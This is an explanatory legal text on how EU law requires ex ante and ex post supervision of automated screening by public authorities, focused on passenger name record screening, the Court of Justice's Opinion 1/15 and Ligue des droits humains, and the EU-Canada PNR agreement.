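# Supervision of automated decision-making systems before and after deployment under EU law

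## What is supervised, when, and by whom?

Public authorities in the European Union use software to help decide whom to stop at a border, whose benefit claim to investigate and which visa application needs a closer look. EU law requires checks on these systems before an authority uses them on real cases (*ex ante* supervision), and again while they run or after someone contests a result (*ex post* supervision). The requirements come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the case law of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, data protection legislation and, where a system uses artificial intelligence, the AI Act. No single statute lists them all. Much of the case law arose from the screening of air passengers.

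Suppose a woman books a flight from Montreal to Brussels. The airline's reservation system creates a passenger name record (PNR) with 19 headings of data, including her name, contact details, itinerary, means of payment, seat and baggage. Between 24 and 48 hours before departure, the airline sends this record to Belgium's Passenger Information Unit, the national office that receives and screens PNR data. It sends the data again once boarding has closed. The unit's software compares the record with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. It may also check the record against pre-set criteria, which are rules describing conduct that investigators associate with terrorism or serious crime. If the software finds a match, known as a hit, an official must examine it individually and by non-automated means, and Belgian law gives the unit 24 hours to do so. Only if the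 official confirms the hit does the unit pass it to the police or another competent authority, which then decides what to do about her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), usually cited as *Ligue des droits humains* after the Belgian human rights organisation that brought the case, describes this procedure and remains the fullest judicial treatment of it.

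### The parts of the system

In *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law*, Hofmann and Pflücke (2024) describe automated decision-making as software that supports or replaces elements of human decision-making. They write that its effects on public decisions depend on the technology, its relation to the databases, and its relation to the humans involved. All three factors are present in the passenger's case, and each can go wrong separately.

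The accuracy of automated matching is limited by the records the software reads. An alert that someone forgot to delete will produce a hit however good the matching program is. The booking data compared with those records are unverified, and partly for that reason the Court of Justice of the European Union held that automated analysis of PNR data always carries some margin of error. It also held that the gravity of the intrusion depends essentially on the databases and the criteria, a point that goes back to its *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) on a passenger data agreement with Canada.

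An official who sets a criterion, such as a booking pattern that should trigger a hit, affects everyone who books that way without deciding anything about a particular traveller. *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann, 2021) argues that such programming works in practice like administrative rule-making, and that lawyers should separate the conditions for making the rule from the conditions for an individual decision taken with its help. Checking whether a criterion is lawful as a general rule is therefore different from checking whether a traveller it flags gives grounds for suspicion.

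Authorities have sometimes had an interest in describing a system without the human steps around it. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found that most systems used in migration, asylum and mobility assist officials rather than replace them. Her opening example is a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When two organisations challenged it as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This answer was weak because the risk level determined how closely officials examined an application. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. For supervision, an automated decision-making system therefore includes the software, its databases, its criteria and the human steps around it.

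### When supervision can take place

Supervision can begin when the databases and criteria are chosen. The Passenger Information Unit sets the criteria in cooperation with the authorities that will receive the hits. A data protection officer, whom the unit appoints but who must be able to work independently, monitors the processing. The PNR Directive gives this officer access to "all data processed" by the unit. The Court of Justice of the European Union read those words to include the criteria and the databases, since an officer who sees only passengers' records cannot tell whether the criteria used to select those passengers are discriminatory.

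Assessment and approval come next, before the system handles its first real case. Data protection law requires a written data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. If a high risk remains, the authority planning the processing must consult the data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces data protection law. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act adds a conformity assessment, which is the responsibility of the provider (the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name). The Act also requires some deployers (the parties that use the system) to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Courts can also have a role at this stage. If a Member State responds to a terrorist threat by extending passenger screening to all flights within the EU, that decision must be open to effective review by a court or by an independent administrative body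 whose decisions are binding. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* traces this condition to the Court's 2020 judgment on the mass retention of communications data.

The next check is individual re-examination, in which a person reviews a single automated result. In 2018 and 2019, officials who looked at the records found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were false positives. This check is the least independent, because the reviewer works for the same office that ran the search, but those figures suggest that it removes many errors.

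Once the system is running, the unit must review its criteria regularly and use what it has learned to reduce the number of false positives. The data protection authority can investigate, inspect and audit on its own initiative or after a complaint. If the system falls under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority enforces the Act once the system is on the market or in use. For most high-risk uses in policing and border control, Member States must give this job to a data protection authority or an equally independent body. Legislatures can also order a review of the whole scheme. The PNR Directive required the European Commission to carry one out by May 2020, and the figure of five in six comes from a working document annexed to the Commission's report.

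The last stage is complaint or court review. The passenger can contact the unit's data protection officer, go to court, or complain to the data protection authority, which must investigate and tell her the outcome. A challenge need not concern a particular hit. The Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law itself before Belgium's Constitutional Court, which referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice in October 2019. The Court of Justice answered in June 2022, more than six years after the EU adopted the Directive.

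Whether supervision satisfies EU law can depend on how independent the supervisor is of the system. Belgium had allowed its Passenger Information Unit to approve investigators' requests for passenger records more than six months old. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law precludes this. Such requests need prior review, meaning that a court or an independent administrative body must decide on them before investigators may access the records. The unit is not a third party, because it is itself a law enforcement authority and has staff seconded from police and intelligence services. The Directive also provides for the data protection officer to review such approvals afterwards. This did not make the Belgian arrangement lawful, because a later review cannot prevent improper access.

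### The rights at stake and the test for limiting them

The Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) underlies these duties and has the same legal value as the EU Treaties. It binds EU institutions in everything they do, but it binds Member States only when they implement EU law, as Belgium does when it applies the PNR Directive.

Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, and its third paragraph requires an independent authority to control compliance. Supervision is therefore part of the right itself, so a state that abolished its data protection authority would breach Article 8 even if all personal data in the country were handled lawfully. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Article 47 guarantees an effective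 remedy before an independent tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated.

Article 41, on good administration, gives people the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, to see their file and to receive reasons for the decision. By its wording, however, it covers only the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union, so the passenger cannot rely on it against a Belgian office. Good administration is also an unwritten general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they act within the scope of that law. Hofmann and Mihaescu use the article and the principle as a test case for how the EU's several sources of fundamental rights relate to one another, and they find the scope of each difficult to define.

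The rights to privacy and data protection are not absolute. Article 52(1) sets out when the law may limit them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union applied that test in *Ligue des droits humains*. The Court first asked whether there was an interference, for which the threshold is low. Handing personal data to a public authority interferes with the rights in Articles 7 and 8 however the authority later uses the data, even if they are not sensitive and nobody suffers any inconvenience. The Court called the interference in this case "undeniably serious" because the screening is continuous and covers everyone who flies.

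The limitation must also be provided for by law, so the act permitting the interference must itself define how far the interference goes. The act may use fairly open terms, which the Court may make more precise through interpretation.

The limitation must also respect the essence of the right. This condition involves no balancing, so a measure that destroys the essence fails however important its aim. The PNR Directive satisfied it because the data mainly concern air travel, and the Directive forbids processing sensitive data and allows processing only to combat terrorism and serious crime. Breaches are rare, but *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* discusses one found in *Schrems I*, where the Court annulled a Commission decision allowing transfers of personal data to the United States because it destroyed the essence of the rights to privacy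 and judicial protection.

Finally, proportionality requires the measure to pursue an objective of general interest and be capable of contributing to it. Fighting terrorism and serious crime plainly qualifies as such an objective. It was less obvious that the screening contributes to it, given how often the hits were wrong. The Court accepted that it does, since the system had identified some dangerous passengers, but added that the screening's suitability essentially depends on the proper working of the human check. On this reasoning, a unit that accepted hits without properly checking them would not only wrong the individuals but also undermine the legal case for the whole scheme.

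The measure must then be strictly necessary, going no further than its aim requires. The legislation must therefore contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse, and the need for safeguards is greater when the processing is automated. Most of the supervision duties in the case law come from this standard, which also limits how long the units may keep data. The Directive sets a five-year period for all passengers. The Court accepted this for the first six months, but after that it allowed storage only for passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk. Finally, the importance of the objective must be proportionate to the seriousness of the interference.

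The Court upheld the PNR Directive but read into it safeguards that the text does not spell out. It relied on the principle that a provision open to more than one reading should be read consistently with the Charter. For example, the Directive expressly requires outside approval only when investigators request records more than six months old, but the Court extended this requirement to earlier requests.

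### Which texts bind

Legislation binds, in two forms. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive obliges Member States to achieve a result through their own laws. Five acts matter most:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the general rules on personal data for companies and most public bodies.
- The Law Enforcement Directive governs personal data that police and other competent authorities process in order to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.
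- Regulation 2018/1725 sets the data protection rules for the EU's own institutions and agencies, under the supervision of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).
- The PNR Directive governs the transfer of passenger records to national units and what those units may do with them.
- The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and leaves out ordinary software that merely executes rules written by people.

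More than one of these acts can apply to the same record. The GDPR applies when the airline collects the passenger's data and sends them to Brussels. When the unit screens them for terrorism or serious crime, the PNR Directive and the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead. This matters to the passenger because, as Palmiotto notes, the Law Enforcement Directive sets lower transparency standards than the GDPR.

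Judgments of the Court of Justice are also binding. When a national court refers a question, the Court interprets EU law or rules on the validity of an EU act, and the national court must decide its case accordingly. Other national courts and authorities must follow the same interpretation. The Court does not strike down national legislation itself. In *Ligue des droits humains*, it explained what the PNR Directive precludes and left the Belgian court to apply that to the Belgian statute.

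Advocates General are members of the Court who propose a solution before the judges decide. Their Opinions do not bind the judges, but the judges often agree with them, which is why lawyers read the Opinions closely. In the Belgian case, the judges followed Advocate General Pitruzzella on points including which databases the units may search.

Opinions of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on draft laws and agreements offer guidance but are not binding. The same is true of statements by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and the EDPS. These bodies have binding powers in other roles. A data protection authority can order an organisation to stop processing data, and the EDPB can settle certain disputes between national authorities.

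The Court's own Opinions on international agreements are binding, despite the name. Under Article 218(11) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Member State, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the Treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the Member States revise the Treaties.

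The history of the agreement with Canada, which the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in Opinion 1/15, shows how much these differences matter. The EDPS delivered an opinion on the proposals in September 2013. The Council did not have to follow it, and decided to sign the agreement little more than two months later. The EU and Canada signed in June 2014. Parliament, whose consent the Council still needed, asked the Court for an opinion in January 2015, and Advocate General Mengozzi gave his non-binding view in September 2016. On 26 July 2017, the Court answered that the agreement "may not be concluded in its current form", in the words of its *Press Release No 84/17* (2017).

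## Why must databases and criteria be identified in advance?

When the passenger from Montreal flies home from Brussels, the airline sends her booking data to Canada. Canadian law requires airlines to give the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) electronic access to these records before a flight arrives. EU data protection law forbids such transfers to a country without adequate protection unless appropriate safeguards are in place. A 2006 agreement allowed airlines to comply with both laws, but it expired in September 2009. Negotiators initialled a draft replacement in May 2013, which the Court of Justice of the European Union examined in *Opinion 1/15 of the Court* (2017).

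The European Parliament referred the draft agreement with Canada to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had never before ruled on whether a draft international agreement complied with the Charter. The Court accepted the systematic transfer of every passenger's data in principle but found several provisions incompatible with fundamental rights. One of the gaps concerned the criteria and databases that the Canadian software would use.

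### How the Canadian screening worked

Canada would use the data mainly as an "intelligence tool". Its software would check every record against criteria and databases before the aircraft landed, much as the Belgian unit's software does. Travellers it flagged might face extra checks at the border, and depending on the results, officials could take binding decisions about them.

Canada could analyse a traveller's record without any prior reason to suspect her. A police investigation normally starts from a fact about the person, but here any suspicion came from the analysis itself. The Court also observed that the analysis could produce additional information about private life. A single booking field seldom reveals much, but a whole record can show travel habits, relationships, financial circumstances, diet and state of health. The screening then adds an official assessment that the traveller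 may be a risk.

### From the scope of the interference to the criteria

In paragraph 139, the Court of Justice of the European Union started from the requirement of Article 52(1) that the act permitting an interference must itself define the scope of that interference. A statute that authorised an agency to screen passengers but let the agency decide how intrusively to do so would fail this test.

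The Court strictly applied the related requirement for clear and precise rules to the list of data that airlines would send. It rejected a heading for frequent flyer benefits, "(free tickets, upgrades, etc.)", partly because of the word "etc.". It also rejected a heading for general remarks because this free-text field could contain information unrelated to fighting crime. Canada had undertaken to delete any data outside the list, but this could not solve the problem because the list did not make clear which data fell outside it.

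A further difficulty is that automated analysis has a margin of error, which the Court attributed both to unverified booking data and to criteria set before anyone had seen the passenger. The Commission, which had negotiated the agreement, and the French Government both conceded at the hearing that some error is unavoidable.

The Court had less evidence about the size of the error. It wrote that the margin "appears to be significant", relying on an EDPS opinion, published in the Official Journal in 2008, on an earlier proposal for passenger screening within the EU. That opinion did not concern the Canadian system, and the Court cited no error rate from it or any other source. This is weak support for "significant", although the high share of false positives later found in the EU's own screening suggests that the EDPS was right. The legal argument does not depend on the exact rate, because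 it requires only that the system will flag some travellers by mistake.

Paragraph 172 ties the extent of the interference to the criteria and the databases because they determine which travellers the software selects, and how many. A system that compares names with a short, current list of wanted people would send far fewer innocent people to a secondary inspection than one that flags every young man who pays cash for a one-way ticket, even if both read the same booking data under the same treaty.

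The law must define the scope of the interference. The criteria and databases determine that scope, so the law must regulate them in advance. The Court did not state this argument so explicitly, but paragraphs 139 and 172 lead to that conclusion when read together.

The draft already had a general non-discrimination clause, and it barred Canada from taking significantly adverse decisions about a passenger solely on the basis of automated processing. The Court interpreted that bar as requiring an individual re-examination of every hit. Re-examination can spare a traveller the consequences of a wrong hit, but it does not reduce the number of people the software flags.

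The Court therefore set conditions for the criteria and databases. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. They should lead officials to individuals who might be under a "reasonable suspicion" of taking part in terrorism or serious transnational crime, so a criterion that only identifies unusual travellers is not enough. The ban on discrimination means at least that no measure may assume that a traveller's ethnic origin, religion, health or similar characteristic is relevant in itself, regardless of what the traveller has done.

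The databases must be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada uses to fight terrorism and serious transnational crime. This last condition would prevent the CBSA from checking every passenger against a register of unpaid parking fines, for example. The Court also wanted the two governments to examine the criteria and databases in their joint reviews of the agreement.

Advocate General Mengozzi had reached a similar result ten months earlier. He too started from the observation that the data are mainly used to compare bookings with criteria and databases. He concluded that the agreement itself should contain principles and explicit rules for the criteria and databases, to limit the people targeted, as far as possible, to those under reasonable suspicion. The Court adopted his reasonable suspicion test but required somewhat less of the agreement's text. According to the Court's press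 release, the agreement should "provide that" the criteria will be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. Negotiators can meet that requirement by including those three words in the treaty, while rules of the kind Mengozzi had in mind would arguably have to give the agency some guidance on how to choose a criterion.

### What the Court accepted as evidence that screening works

Before assessing strict necessity, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the screening was suited to protecting public security. It relied on a Commission communication, which stated that advance analysis speeds up border checks, and on one set of figures. Between April 2014 and March 2015, 28 million travellers flew between the EU and Canada, and the processing of PNR data led to 178 arrests among them, or about one for every 157,000 travellers. The Court held that the transfer and processing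 of the data "may be regarded as being appropriate" for that purpose.

This was a low threshold, perhaps rightly, since a measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim. But the arrest figure is weak evidence of the criteria's quality. The Commission passed it on from the CBSA, which runs the screening. The Opinion does not state how many of the 178 were terrorism suspects, how many were later convicted, or how many the border officers would have stopped anyway.

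More importantly, it does not give the number of hits. Even if every arrest began with a hit, the 178 arrests are consistent with very different hit rates, as two hypothetical ones show. If the software flagged one traveller in 100,000, it produced 280 hits, and nearly two in three led to an arrest. If it flagged one in 1,000, it produced 28,000 hits, and fewer than one in 150 led to an arrest. In the second case, almost 28,000 people would have come under official suspicion without being arrested.

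The total also combines two methods of screening. Some of the arrests may have followed a match with a list of wanted people, and those arrests don't show that a rule about booking patterns works. To judge whether a criterion is reliable, a legislator or supervisor would need separate figures for that criterion's hits and their outcomes.

### Software is not law

Hofmann, whose work on cyber-delegation compares programming such systems with administrative rule-making, makes a broader constitutional argument for settling the databases and criteria in advance: software is not "law" within the meaning of Article 52(1) of the Charter, so an authority cannot satisfy the Charter by pointing to its program, however precisely the code defines who will trigger a hit. A legal act must set out the essential choices, and the code may only implement them.

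One passage in Opinion 1/15 gives this some indirect support. Parliament had argued that the agreement was not "law" because it was not a legislative act. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, reasoning that an agreement in this field is the external equivalent of legislation because it needs Parliament's approval, just as a statute on the same subject would. The Court added that nobody had claimed the agreement was insufficiently accessible or predictable. A screening program cannot be considered law on the same grounds, since no parliament votes on it and the people it affects can seldom read it. However, the Court was not discussing software, so the passage does not settle the point.

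Hofmann draws an analogy with two existing limits on delegation. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a legislative act to give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the act's non-essential elements. The legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and decide the essential elements itself.

The other limit comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies governed by Belgian private law run a scheme of levies on scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review, but not a wide discretion. Delegating such discretion replaces the institution's choices with those of the outside body and transfers responsibility to that body.

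Applied to passenger screening, the analogy separates choices about people's rights from technical settings. Whether an unusual route may count as a ground for stopping someone and whether the authority may consider a traveller's age are choices about rights. Whether a route needs two stopovers or three to count as unusual looks more like a technical setting. The line is not always clear, because lowering the threshold from three stopovers to one could flag a large share of all long-distance passengers, which would make it an essential choice.

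The analogy has limits. Article 290 governs what the EU legislature may delegate to the Commission, and *Meroni* concerned organisations with staff and a legal identity. A program has neither, and any discretion belongs to the officials who configure it or the company that builds it. Hofmann's argument is therefore most convincing as a test of whether those people have made a decision that belonged to the legislature. It fits especially well where a contractor designs the risk model, because public power then passes to a private body much as it did in *Meroni*. For a national system, any binding requirement would still have to come from Article 52(1), since Article 290 does not regulate how Member States delegate.

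### How much detail can a statute hold?

A legislature might reply that no statute can contain working screening rules, because smugglers can change their routes within weeks but a treaty takes years to amend. The Court seems to have accepted this in paragraph 198 of Opinion 1/15, which allowed Canada to use all passengers' data to check whether the existing criteria are still reliable and to define new ones. That permission would make little sense if the criteria had to appear in the agreement itself. The opinion therefore requires the law to set standards for the criteria but leaves the authority to write the criteria.

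Other parts of the Opinion show that a legal text can be precise without being exhaustive. The draft defined serious transnational crime partly as offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years under Canadian law, and the Court found this clear enough. The Court also accepted that the draft did not name the Canadian authority that would receive the data, where Canada had to identify that authority to the Commission before the agreement entered into force.

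Legislatures could use the same techniques for screening. A statute could name the databases, or require the authority to notify a list of them before first use. For criteria, it could state which kinds of conduct may count, exclude certain characteristics, and specify who must approve a new rule. Such a statute would go further than the three adjectives, and the authority could still replace the rules themselves as crime patterns change if they were set out in a subordinate act or a recorded decision.

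### Does publishing the criteria help people evade them?

If smugglers learn that a last-minute cash booking triggers a check, they can book early and pay by card. When considering whether Canada could screen fewer people, Mengozzi thought that a scheme which distinguished passengers by region of origin or age might invite circumvention once people knew of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise reasoned that excluding certain categories of passengers or areas of origin would make it possible to get round the screening, and it relied on this when it accepted the transfer of all passengers' data.

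The objection is strong for exact rules and thresholds, but much weaker for the other matters the law must settle. Naming the databases gives away little, because a fugitive cannot remove himself from a list of wanted people by learning that the border agency consults it, although he may decide not to fly. Publishing a rule that ethnic origin must not count does not help a smuggler.

Even when a rule is sensitive, an authority can identify the criterion in advance without publishing it. It can fix the rule in writing before use and show it in confidence to an independent supervisor, who can then compare the approved rule with the one that actually ran. Travellers, however, have to rely on the supervisor because they cannot judge whether an unpublished rule is specific or discriminatory.

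### The renegotiated agreement with Canada

New negotiations led to a preliminary agreement in October 2023, according to the European Parliament. The two sides signed the treaty in Italy on 4 October 2024, alongside a meeting of G7 interior ministers, as the Government of Canada announced in *Canada and the European Union sign agreement to enhance border security* (2024).

Article 15 of the *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) follows the Court's wording closely. Canada must base automated processing on "non-discriminatory, specific and reliable pre-established models and criteria". These must enable the Canadian authority to identify people who might be under a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious transnational crime. The databases must be reliable and up to date, and the Article again bars significantly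 adverse decisions based solely on automated processing. A separate provision prohibits all processing of sensitive data and requires the authority to delete any it receives.

The text is looser than the Opinion in one respect. The Court limited the databases to those that Canada uses against terrorism and serious transnational crime. Article 15 refers to all the purposes in Article 3, which also include protecting a person's vital interests in exceptional cases, such as during a serious public health risk. Article 15 also allows automated processing for that purpose. The Court found the vital interests exception itself clear and sufficiently narrow, so the extension may well be defensible, but the Court did not approve it for databases.

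The agreement also does not identify any database or criterion. Before it enters into force, Canada must notify the Commission which authorities will receive the data, supervise the processing and decide on later uses, but it does not have to name the databases. The Canadian authority must state on its website, among other things, why it collects the data and how it protects them, but not how it selects travellers. In joint reviews, the two parties must examine whether the criteria and databases are reliable, relevant and up to date, which gives the EU some insight into them later.

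The negotiators answered the Court's objections to the data headings with specific detail, but they answered its objections on the criteria mostly by repeating the Court's own adjectives. Where the old draft's list of booking data had "etc.", the new annex specifies the frequent flyer number, the membership level and the alliance code, among other items. It also specifies whose contact details airlines may send.

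The EU has completed its ratification of the EU-Canada PNR agreement. Parliament gave its consent on 12 March 2025 and the Council concluded the agreement on 14 April 2025, as Wahl reported in *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*. The Canadian government tabled the agreement in the House of Commons on 15 September 2025, according to openparliament.ca (2025). It enters into force only when both parties have notified each other that their procedures are complete.

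The CBSA's *Forward Regulatory Plan* includes amendments Canada must make before it can ratify the agreement, among them new time limits for keeping and masking data and the repeal of the Government of Canada's *Protection of Passenger Information Regulations* (2005). Those regulations had not been repealed by 17 June 2026. As far as public records show, the agreement was therefore not yet in force at that date, nearly nine years after the Court's Opinion. Once it is in force, Canada must apply it to all the PNR data it then holds, including records it received earlier.

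## What standards must the databases and criteria meet?

Unlike the draft agreement with Canada, the 2016 PNR Directive expressly requires screening criteria to be "targeted, proportionate and specific". Passenger Information Units must also apply them without discrimination. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case decided on 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what a unit must do to meet these requirements. It drew a fairly detailed set of working rules from a single provision, Article 6.

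Article 6 allows two forms of screening. The first finds people the authorities already know about by checking databases "relevant" to fighting terrorism and serious crime, including those on persons or objects sought or under alert. The second uses pre-set criteria and can pick out people nobody is looking for yet. The Court added that national legislation must contain clear and precise rules for choosing the databases and the criteria, so a Member State cannot simply copy Article 6 into national law and leave the rest to the unit.

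### Which databases may the unit search?

The word "including" implies that lists of wanted people are only some of the relevant databases, but the Directive does not identify the others or specify whether they must belong to public authorities.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that a broad reading of the Directive would let a unit search the databases of the intelligence services using the details in a booking, and mine the results to build a detailed profile of someone who had only bought a plane ticket. The Court found this disproportionate and held that units may use only databases on persons or objects sought or under alert. The Directive says that units "may" compare data with relevant databases, and the Court held that they must use this discretion to stay within the databases that the text clearly identifies. This is stricter than Opinion 1/15, which did not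 limit Canada to lists of wanted people.

The databases must also meet the standards that Article 6 sets for criteria. The rules for entering a person in a database must be based on objective and non-discriminatory factors. Each database must be managed by the police or another competent authority or, if it is an EU or international database, used by such an authority in its work against terrorism and serious crime.

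In its review of the Directive, the European Commission (2020) reported that most units compared bookings with national police databases, Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents, and the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts shared between European countries. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* suggests that units are still allowed to use the Interpol database, but casts doubt on whether they may use the Visa Information System or Eurodac, the asylum database, because both were created to manage migration.

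The SIS is a harder case because its alerts vary widely in seriousness. An alert can rest on a European Arrest Warrant for an offence with a maximum sentence of only one year, whereas the PNR Directive requires a maximum of at least three years. The article concludes that units must match passengers only with the more serious alerts. The judgment supports that result but does not settle when units must filter the alerts. The Court generally accepted databases of people sought or under alert, and mentioned the individual re-examination of hits as one point at which units must exclude offences the Directive does not cover. Filtering before the comparison would protect more people, since someone wanted for a minor offence would never become a hit.

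The rule that entries must be non-discriminatory is difficult to apply. If police stop members of one ethnic group more often, they will also record that group more often, and the screening will reproduce the pattern. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the Court for making the units responsible for compliance without explaining how they could verify it. The criticism is fair, because an official in Brussels can check that an alert exists and is current, but can hardly reconstruct why police in another country took an interest in a particular person.

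### The link with serious crime and air travel

The Directive defines serious crimes as listed offences, such as drug trafficking, murder and fraud, that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years under national law. The maximum sentence is only a rough guide to how serious an offence is, because a statute may allow three years for an offence that courts usually punish with a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore required Member States to keep ordinary crime out of the system even if it meets this definition.

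The Court also required the offence to have an objective link, at least an indirect one, with air travel, a condition that the Directive does not state. Hijacking an aircraft has a direct link, and so do many cases of drug or human trafficking. Other offences have an indirect link if someone flies to prepare them or to escape prosecution. The European Commission described a case that probably qualifies, in which police wanted four members of a criminal group for the kidnapping and attempted murder of a 17-year-old. Passenger data showed that one of them was on a flight from Asia, and officers arrested him when he landed.

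A man wanted for a fraud committed entirely in his home town would seem to fall outside the system when he flies abroad on holiday. A match shows only that the police want the passenger, so the software cannot easily distinguish his case from one where the offence is connected to the flight. Someone has to examine the offence to see whether there is a connection.

### What may a criterion look for?

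National authorities gave the European Commission several examples of the indicators they use. These include a booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to favour, a route both longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, luggage that does not fit the length of the stay, and a ticket bought for somebody else with a suspected trafficker's credit card.

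The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the reasonable suspicion test from Opinion 1/15 and explained how a criterion can meet it. Passenger information units may consider how people behave when they prepare for and take a flight, if the authorities' findings and experience suggest that people who behave this way may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

Article 6 forbids criteria based on a person's race or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on this list, although the passport data that airlines send may include all three. Assessments that use them must still be non-discriminatory. A rule that flagged every young man of a certain nationality would in any case have difficulty meeting the Court's test, because it describes no conduct.

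In paragraph 200, the Court required criteria to take account of both "incriminating" and "exonerating" circumstances. It took the idea from the Commission's answer to one of its questions and gave no example. A rule might, for instance, flag anyone who pays cash at the last minute for a ticket on a route that drug couriers often use. That rule would flag some couriers, but also a family on its way to a funeral. If the unit adds that young children on the same booking count against a hit, the software should not flag the family.

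This can help only to a limited extent, because the software can use only the information in the booking. That may include the children's ages, but it will not include the funeral. A man travelling alone to the same funeral would remain a hit until an official looked at his record, and perhaps afterwards.

*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* finds a weakness in the material that units use to develop their criteria. Passengers mistype their details, airlines sometimes enter fictitious names or passport numbers when a booking changes late, and there are few confirmed cases of crime to learn patterns from. Units may then rely on their officers' experience, which can reflect the officers' biases. The Court expressly allowed units to use that experience, but it required them to revise the criteria regularly in light of results and ruled out systems that rewrite their own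 criteria without human intervention or review.

### Neutral rules that disadvantage a group

Under the Directive, criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted this as also prohibiting indirect discrimination. Units must therefore define criteria so that even neutrally worded ones do not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.

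Suppose, for example, that 100,000 people fly on a group of routes, and 10,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority with relatives at the destination. Members of this minority often book late and pay cash. A rule about late cash bookings flags 100 of them (1%), but only 180 of the other 90,000 passengers (0.2%). The minority makes up 10% of the passengers but about 36% of the hits.

Such a rule may not always be unlawful, although the judgment's wording suggests that it is. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* describes indirect discrimination as justifiable in principle, for instance if an authority shows that the booking pattern helps to find traffickers. The Court's paragraph on neutral criteria contains no such exception, and the words "in no circumstances" point against one. But few air routes carry an ethnically representative mix of passengers, so if every disproportion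 made a rule unlawful, units could hardly use routes as a criterion. The Court accepted elsewhere that units may consider travel behaviour. National courts will probably have to assess how large the disadvantage is and what evidence supports the rule.

They will also need figures, which the units may not have. Because the Directive forbids the processing of PNR data that reveal ethnic origin, a unit cannot simply count how many of its hits concern members of a minority. National authorities told the European Commission that their systems delete sensitive data, making it impossible to design criteria based on ethnicity or religion. At most, this addresses direct discrimination. As Advocate General Pitruzzella pointed out in the Belgian case, names, addresses and travel dates that coincide with a religious holiday can reveal much the same information, and a unit cannot screen passengers without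 names and dates. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* adds that discovering which data act as a substitute for a protected characteristic may require statistical analysis. The Court gave no guidance on how to carry out such an analysis.

The Directive's list of booking data includes a heading for "general remarks", where an airline might record a request for a special meal or a wheelchair. The Court limited this heading to the information about unaccompanied minors that the Directive lists in brackets, so meal requests that hint at a passenger's religion should no longer reach the unit.

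### How many hits are wrong?

For 2019, the European Commission reported that automated screening flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units had collected. After manual review, the units passed on 0.11% to the competent authorities. The rates for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Applied to one million passengers, they give the following numbers:

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
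| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after manual review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Discarded | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of hits discarded | 84% | 81% |

The judgment puts the share of false positives in those years at "at least five out of six", or 83%. The Commission's rates for 2019 are slightly lower. Rounding does not explain the gap, but the gap is too small to affect the legal argument. The growth in the number of hits may matter more, since the software flagged more than twice as large a share of passengers in 2019 as in 2018.

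The number of discarded hits is a minimum count of the errors, because the 1,100 people whose hits the units passed on to other authorities in 2019 were not necessarily involved in any crime. The Commission did not report how many were. Some units did not know either, and complained that the authorities receiving their hits gave them little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection or unfinished investigations.

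The figures combine hits from criteria with matches against databases, so they also do not show how well the criteria work. The Commission's example of a false positive is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watch list. In a letter to the Commission about the review, the EDPB (2021) explained that this is likely to happen often because airlines collect booking data for their own purposes and do not always record a date of birth. Comparing this data with the SIS will therefore almost inevitably produce matches that are false or that nobody can verify.

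### Why did the Court accept this error rate?

The Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged that the software's many false positives, and the possibility that it misses dangerous people, limit the system's suitability. It still held that the system was suitable, because the screening had found some dangerous passengers and an official checks every hit.

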